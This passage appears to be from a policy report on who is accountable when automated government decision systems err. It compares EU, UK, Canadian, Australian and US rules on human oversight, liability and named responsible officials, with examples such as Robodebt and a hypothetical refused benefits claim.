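The British law has two advantages. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' warning about token reviewers into the statute. It also grants the right to a human directly, even when another law authorises the decision, whereas the EU leaves that to national legislation. Its weakness is that ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A government with a backlog could be tempted to set a low standard, though parliament would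 have to approve the regulations.

### Who pays for a defective program

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the program did, though the victim would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

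Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of carelessness, much as Helen Nissenbaum wanted in 1996. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A supplier like FAST, which wrote Michigan's fraud software, couldn't defeat a claim merely by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

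But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became clinically depressed because of a false debt might have a claim. Purely financial loss doesn't count, and neither does discrimination by itself. Most of the people in Michigan would have recovered nothing under the directive, because the software caused them only financial loss.

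People can also claim compensation from an organisation whose breach of the GDPR causes them damage, which can include financial loss and distress. They must prove both the damage and its connection to the breach, which is difficult when the office might have refused their application anyway.

### Green's objection to human oversight

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch a program's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that staff be able to depart from the program's advice, and others required meaningful human involvement.

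Green argued that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. He also thought the policies did harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency and its supplier blame the employee who was supposed to be watching it.

Green proposed that before using a system, an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the agency's case. Article 27 of the AI Act resembles this proposal, but a public body can comply by describing its oversight without testing it. Under Green's rule, Australia's health department would have had to compare its aged-care tool with clinicians' judgement before launch, instead of announcing a review afterwards.

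Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the diagnosis. They warn that bad oversight creates an "illusion of human control", in which people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they treat this as a design problem, and they define good oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent and less severe. One of the group, Johann Laux, had previously criticised the AI Act's approach to automation bias.

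They also divide the work among several people. One person checks individual results as they appear, another looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed, and a third enforces the law. Suppose a program misreads foreign pension records and wrongly refuses 100 people, whose claims go to 100 different caseworkers. Each caseworker sees one odd refusal and may let it stand. An analyst who compares refusal rates by the country that pays the pension can find the fault in an afternoon.

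This answers part of Green's objection, because it relies less on one tired person staying alert. It also moves much closer to his position, since managers and the institution now do much of the overseeing. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template for recording who does what, but someone still has to test whether offices that use them make fewer mistakes.

Green's evidence also applies more to routine checking than to complaints. A reviewer looking for errors unaided has only the file, but a claimant who contests a refusal can supply a letter missing from it. Australia's aged-care reviewers changed most of the decisions they ruled on, even though they had little freedom to do so. A right to contest can therefore help claimants even if routine human approval is almost useless. But it helps only those who use it, and few of the American insurers' refusals of nursing care led to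 an appeal.

Defenders of automation can fairly object that Green holds programs to a standard that offices never applied to their staff. The Los Angeles caseworkers who answered questions on food stamps without a chatbot got only 49% right. If an agency has to prove a new system's worth before using it, the old errors continue in the meantime. The best response is to make the agency test the program against the existing process, and require the program only to do better.

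### One refused claim

Suppose that in February 2027 Marta, who lives in an EU country, claims unemployment benefit of €1,000 a month. The benefits office uses a program, bought in 2025, that was trained on past claims. It recommends refusal because her former employer's record shows that she resigned, although she was made redundant. A caseworker approves the refusal after 30 seconds.

1. **Who decided?** Marta's lawyer asks how long staff spend on each case and how often they depart from the program. The office discloses that they changed 10 of the last 5,000 recommended refusals. This proves little by itself, since the program might usually be right. But it also turns out that caseworkers can't open the employer's file without a supervisor's permission. Together with the 30 seconds, that is a strong argument that the decision was solely automated.

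2. **Does an exception apply?** The office needs a national law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants. It has always maintained that its caseworkers decide, so it may never have asked parliament for one. If it didn't, the refusal breaches the GDPR.

3. **What was the reason?** Marta asks for an explanation, which the office must normally give within a month. Following the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it should tell her that the recorded resignation made the difference. If a court finds instead that the caseworker really decided, she loses this right. Article 86 was meant for that situation, but the program is an older system, so the office may have until August 2030. She would have to rely on whatever reasons national law requires for a refusal.

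4. **Who can change it?** She sends in her redundancy letter, demands that the office correct the record and asks for a person with the power to reconsider. She should also appeal under national benefits law before the deadline. The GDPR entitles her to a proper procedure, not to the benefit, and a careful human could still lawfully refuse her on some other ground.

5. **Who pays?** She wins after five months and receives €5,000 in arrears under benefits law. By then she has lost her flat and spent €1,800 on moving. The new Product Liability Directive doesn't help, because her loss is purely financial and the program was on the market before the directive applied. She can claim the €1,800 from the office under the GDPR if she proves that its breach caused the loss. Her claim is against the office as a whole, and nothing in the GDPR or the AI Act obliges it to tell her which manager decided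 that 30 seconds was enough.

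## Rules that make a named official answerable

Marta could sue her benefits office without ever learning which manager decided that 30 seconds was enough. Canada, Australia, Britain and the United States have tried rules that, before anything goes wrong, make someone identified by name or job responsible for a system or for the part of the organisation that runs it. The rules differ in how senior that person is, what they have the power to change, and what happens to them if they do the job badly.

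### Canada: riskier systems need a more senior signature

Canada's federal government has had such a rule since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program responsible for the automated system it uses. This official, a senior civil servant usually two steps below the minister, must complete and publish an impact assessment before the system starts, have the system tested for bias, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

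A department's top civil servant can give these duties to "any other person", which, read literally, could be someone quite junior. In a draft amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2024) proposed changing the phrase to "senior official".

The impact assessment is a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and the answers put the system at one of four levels. As the directive stood in 2024, the levels worked like this:

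| Level | Likely effect on people | Must a human make the final decision? | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | No | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | No | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Yes | The department's top civil servant |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | Yes | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

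A human must make the final decision once a system reaches Level III, which happens when it scores more than half of the available risk points. But if the answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of their available points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A system at 58% would fall to about 49%, which is Level II, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision because it had promised good safeguards. The department answers the questions itself, though from Level II upwards it must have at least one qualified expert review the system and publish the findings.

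The directive covers more than Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to any program that helps an officer decide, so a department can't avoid it by having a person approve the program's output. It also covers rules-based algorithms that replace or assist judgement, but not programs that only do calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation.

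On the better reading, the directive would have applied to Robodebt, because the program replaced an officer's judgement about whether there was enough evidence for a debt. But the officials deciding whether it applied would have been the ones who already thought averaging was routine, and they could easily have argued that dividing a year's wages by 26 was only a calculation.

The law that created the Canada Revenue Agency exempts it from the directive. The agency collects taxes, but it also pays the national child benefit. In the Netherlands, the tax authority was responsible for the childcare benefits scandal.

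### What the visa assessment told applicants

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how much affected people learn from these published assessments. It studies a program that Canada's immigration department uses to sort temporary visa applications from abroad. The program ranks applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make every refusal and still screen applicants the program has found eligible.

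The department rated the program Level II. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, so most of the assessment is ticked boxes. The assessment lists procedures for testing bias and fixing bad data, but repeatedly notes that the documents are not public. It says the program's reasoning is easy to explain, but gives little detail on which facts the program uses or how it sorts people into tiers. A separate expert review added that the program is a decision tree, a branching series of questions whose path a person can follow.

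Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums on Reddit. About 5% of them, roughly 160, were in groups of posts specifically about temporary visas. In these, applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's results. They asked how much money to show, whether to apply with their families and whether an American visa would speed things up. One person wrote that Canada had refused a friend a visa to change planes, citing insufficient finances. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and the poster asked whether that was not enough.

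An officer wrote that refusal, and the program may have played no part in it. People who are happy with their visas also have little reason to post on the forums, and the researchers don't establish whether anyone there had read the assessment. So the study is weak evidence that the program is unfair, but better evidence that the assessment was written for auditors, who want to know whether a log exists and how often staff retrain the model. An assistant deputy minister could complete it all correctly without helping the man with the layover.

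The study's criticism of the impact rating is stronger. The department assessed the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the program itself does not refuse anyone. One woman on the forums was expecting a baby in November and wanted her parents with her. Officially, a visa refusal is reversible because people can apply again, but a visa granted the following spring would come too late for the birth. The program's sorting of applications helps determine who waits, and a delay could also make her parents miss the birth.

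### Australia: a law, a bill and a plan

Australia had the strongest reason to write rules of this kind. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automated decisions, which Hamilton (2023) reproduces on the parliament's website:

- Recommendation 17.1: the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People should have a clear way to seek a review, departments should explain on their websites how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to see the rules and algorithms.
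- Recommendation 17.2: the government should consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

Neither recommendation would require a named official. Another, 23.7, would let the Public Service Commissioner investigate former agency heads and would allow disciplinary declarations against people who had already left.

The government could easily accept the two recommendations on automation, because it could take as long as it liked to consider a law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as accepted and "ongoing". Almost two years later, the Ombudsman found that the department running the aged-care tool had not followed them.

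By December 2026, Australia had several measures with very different legal force:

| Measure | Status | Who is responsible | Does it cover fixed rules like Robodebt's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy for government | In force since December 2025, but not a law | An "accountable use case owner" for each use of AI | No |
| Disability insurance amendments | Law, passed in August 2026 | The agency's chief executive | Yes, for that agency |
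| General framework for federal agencies | A plan, announced in July 2026 | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Kate Chaney's bill | Before parliament since September 2026 | A human, with the power of override for high-risk uses | Yes |

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) comes closest to Canada's directive. Its first version required agencies to appoint "accountable officials", but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* stated that this did not make them responsible for their agencies' uses of AI. The current policy fills that gap by requiring an owner for each use it covers. The owner must assess the system's impact, monitor the system and repeat the assessment when necessary.

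The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* partly undoes this by allowing an agency to split the owner's role between its business and technology staff, and by allowing the owner to delegate the work. If two people share the role and disagree about who should have tested the system, the problem of many hands returns. The agency must record the owner's name and email address in a register, but the register is internal, so someone whose payment has stopped can't look the owner up.

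In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney points out that the policy has a bigger gap, since it covers only AI and most automated decisions in government come from ordinary rules. The policy would not have required an owner for either Robodebt or the aged-care tool.

### Whose decision is it when nobody made one?

A 2018 Federal Court case gave Australian lawyers a further reason to attach a person to each decision. A taxpayer named Pintarich had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off some interest, but the tax office later demanded the interest. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. On that reasoning, a person may have nothing to rely on or challenge when a computer handles a case without an official.

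The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, sets out the usual solution. A law that allows automated decisions must nominate a human, by position or title, as ultimately responsible. It typically does so by treating the computer's decisions as that person's. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of an agency. Oddly, although the guidance requires a natural person, it also allows the agency itself to be the nominee if it is a separate legal entity.

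This legal fiction is useful because it gives a claimant a decision to appeal against and an office to send the appeal to. But a chief executive can't know about each of a million decisions that the law treats as hers, and nobody could fairly blame her for one wrong result, though she can answer for having switched the program on.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for the support of Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, now has its own rules on automation. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, told a Senate committee in May that a bill amending the scheme would let the agency's chief executive automate a broad range of actions, including many types of decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the same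 powers more narrowly, as covering "some administrative tasks" such as processing claims and payments. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a law can permit far more than an agency currently plans to do, and the next chief executive will have the same powers whatever the current plans are.

On 1 July, the House of Representatives added a requirement that the chief executive publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). Seven days is hardly enough time for outside experts to test a formula and persuade the agency to fix it.

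The planned general framework is still vague. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reported in July that the attorney-general would lead the work. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations to state in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use to make significant decisions about people, and the types of decisions involved. A claimant may learn from this that a program was involved, but not who is responsible for it.

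Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) promises human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, a fast right to review, and openness about where agencies use automation. It would also have the Ombudsman audit such systems, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a site that tracks parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The site records no votes on the bill so far. The government controls the House, so the bill will probably pass only if the government adopts it.

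The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes Chaney warning that the disability scheme is also introducing automated tools to decide who is eligible and how much support they get. She cites a survey in which more than 80% of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions. The 761 respondents were her own constituents and had chosen to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of what Australians in general think. The case for her bill rests much more on Robodebt and the aged-care tool, which support it strongly. An owner required to test the aged-care formula before launch would have had to find the evidence that the department still lacks.

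Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, is less confident in reforms like these. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the new rules protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such disasters. Robodebt began with a promise to save about A$1 billion. A named owner under pressure to deliver that saving might have approved the scheme as readily as Withnell's branch did.

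### Britain's rule for bankers

The policies so far create duties but few personal penalties. Britain went further with the people who run its banks. After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, and in 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that they had claimed ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry. It works in three steps:

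1. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start the job.
2. The firm writes a statement of what each manager is responsible for. Banks and other large firms also keep a map showing how the statements fit together, so that no important area is left without a manager.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area. It must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

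A failure at the bank TSB shows how this applies to software. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a sister company, Sabis. The system broke down, and many people could not use their accounts. In 2022 the regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and the following year one of them fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on assurances that Sabis was ready without properly checking them.

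Abarca had not written the software, and the regulator did not have to show that he had lied or wanted anyone to suffer. In Australia, Kilgour was looking for corruption, so it helped Kathryn Campbell that she had delegated Robodebt to a deputy. A British-style test targets carelessness, which was the main fault in Robodebt. Under that test, the investigator would have gone on to ask whether the head of a department, even after delegating, should have checked the legal basis of a plan to send out hundreds of thousands of debts.

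Britain's rules for senior bank managers would be harder to apply in government. Banks have an independent regulator that can approve and ban their managers, but most government departments have no such outside body. An ombudsman who can only recommend changes is a poor substitute. Britain has also rarely fined senior managers under these rules. The original law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that part before it took effect. Managers who fear a fine may also spend their time collecting memos to prove they were careful, without actually being more careful.

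Some people in Britain want a similar rule for AI. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, proposed a bill in 2023 that would have required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible AI officer. The bill left any penalties to later regulations. It never became law, and he introduced it again in 2025. Financial regulators asked firms in 2022 whether they needed a separate senior manager for AI. Most answered that the existing regime was enough, since a manager responsible for lending is already responsible for a program that decides who gets a loan. The firms had an interest in saying so, but they have a point, because a separate AI officer could give the head of lending somebody else to blame.

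The duty can also fall on the wrong organisation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of the British parliament, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm. If a small local council buys a model from one of these developers, its named manager can refuse to use it but probably can't find out how it works. TSB, by contrast, could demand answers from a company with the same owner.

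### The American waiver

The White House budget office set the American rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

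An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

This makes it possible to trace a missing safeguard to a named person and a written reason. In Michigan, nobody had to sign a statement explaining why MiDAS should be used to accuse people of fraud without being tested. However, the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it, and "critical operations" is easy to interpret broadly when there is a backlog. In Canada, the riskiest systems need approval from ministers outside the department.

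The memorandum would not have covered MiDAS anyway, because Michigan's agency is a state agency and the budget office's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour people have fully defined through rules. Australia's policy has the same gap, which exempts some of the systems that are easiest to test.

### 300 approvals a day

A rule can also name the wrong person. Suppose a benefits office puts a caseworker's name on every letter and gives her 300 of the program's results to approve in an eight-hour day:

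8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 300 = 96 seconds each

If a proper review of a file takes ten minutes, a caseworker can check 48 in an eight-hour day without breaks, and the office needs seven caseworkers to do the work it has given to one. She can't hire the other six. Putting her name on the letter makes it easier to blame her when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give her more time to review each file.

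The British committee wrote that having a human in the loop "is not enough". Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes this and adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on their own judgement in the time they have. Crick, who advises a British government department on science but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes testing human involvement by controllability, authority and contestability. The caseworker may have full authority to reject a result but too little time to exercise it, whereas Australia's aged-care delegates lacked the authority.

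The official in charge of the program can find errors that the caseworker can't. The caseworker signs 300 approvals a day, or 75,000 in a year of 250 working days. If 2% are wrong, that affects 1,500 people, but only about six of those cases reach her each day, among 294 correct ones. The official could have someone examine a random 500 of the year's files for ten minutes each. That would take about 83 hours, or two weeks' work, and should turn up around ten mistakes. If eight of the ten involve the same employer's records, the official can have the data corrected for everyone.

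### The reviewer, the owner or the head of the agency

| Person named | What they can change | What they usually can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline reviewer | One person's result, if they have the power of override | The formula, the cut-off, the number of files in the queue |
| The system's owner | The formula, the data, the testing, the cut-off; ideally, whether the program keeps running | The agency's budget, the legislation |
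| Head of the agency | Staffing, targets, contracts with suppliers, refunds, whether to use the program at all | The legislation; in practice, most individual results |

Naming the reviewer makes sense only for faults she could have noticed and corrected. If she ignores a redundancy letter in the file, she should have to explain why. She shouldn't have to answer for a cut-off someone else chose or a file she had no permission to open. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act help, but they don't specify who must answer if she lacks the time.

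The head of the agency usually knows the least despite having the most power. Sharon Moffett-Massey, for example, took over Michigan's agency after MiDAS had gone live. Dennis Thompson's objection to hierarchical responsibility also applies to a rule that names only the person at the top. The head should have the narrower duty of explaining why he or she approved the program, whether its owner had enough staff and money to test it, and what he or she did when complaints arrived.

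For most failures, the system's owner is the best person to name, provided they have the power to suspend the program. Without that power, the owner is only a more senior moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. An owner in Human Services who could have stopped Robodebt would have had good reason to do so after Carney's ruling in March 2017. Suspending a program is unpopular with people counting on its savings, so the owner also needs some protection from them. Neither Canada's directive nor Australia's policy expressly provides any.

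Officials also change jobs, often before the harm appears. Morrison had left his portfolio before Robodebt started. Britain's regime expects firms to tell an incoming senior manager what they need to know about the job, including unresolved problems. A government could require the same for each automated system, with a signed note listing known faults, open complaints and tests not yet done. The successor could then not plead ignorance of anything on the list, and a fault that the previous owner had left off would be easy to trace.

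A job title, an address that somebody reads and a deadline for replying would be more useful to claimants than the owner's name, which they don't need. Publishing it could expose a civil servant to threats, and the name would be out of date within a couple of years. Australian agencies already keep the owner's name and email address for each use of AI that the policy covers, and send the list to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.
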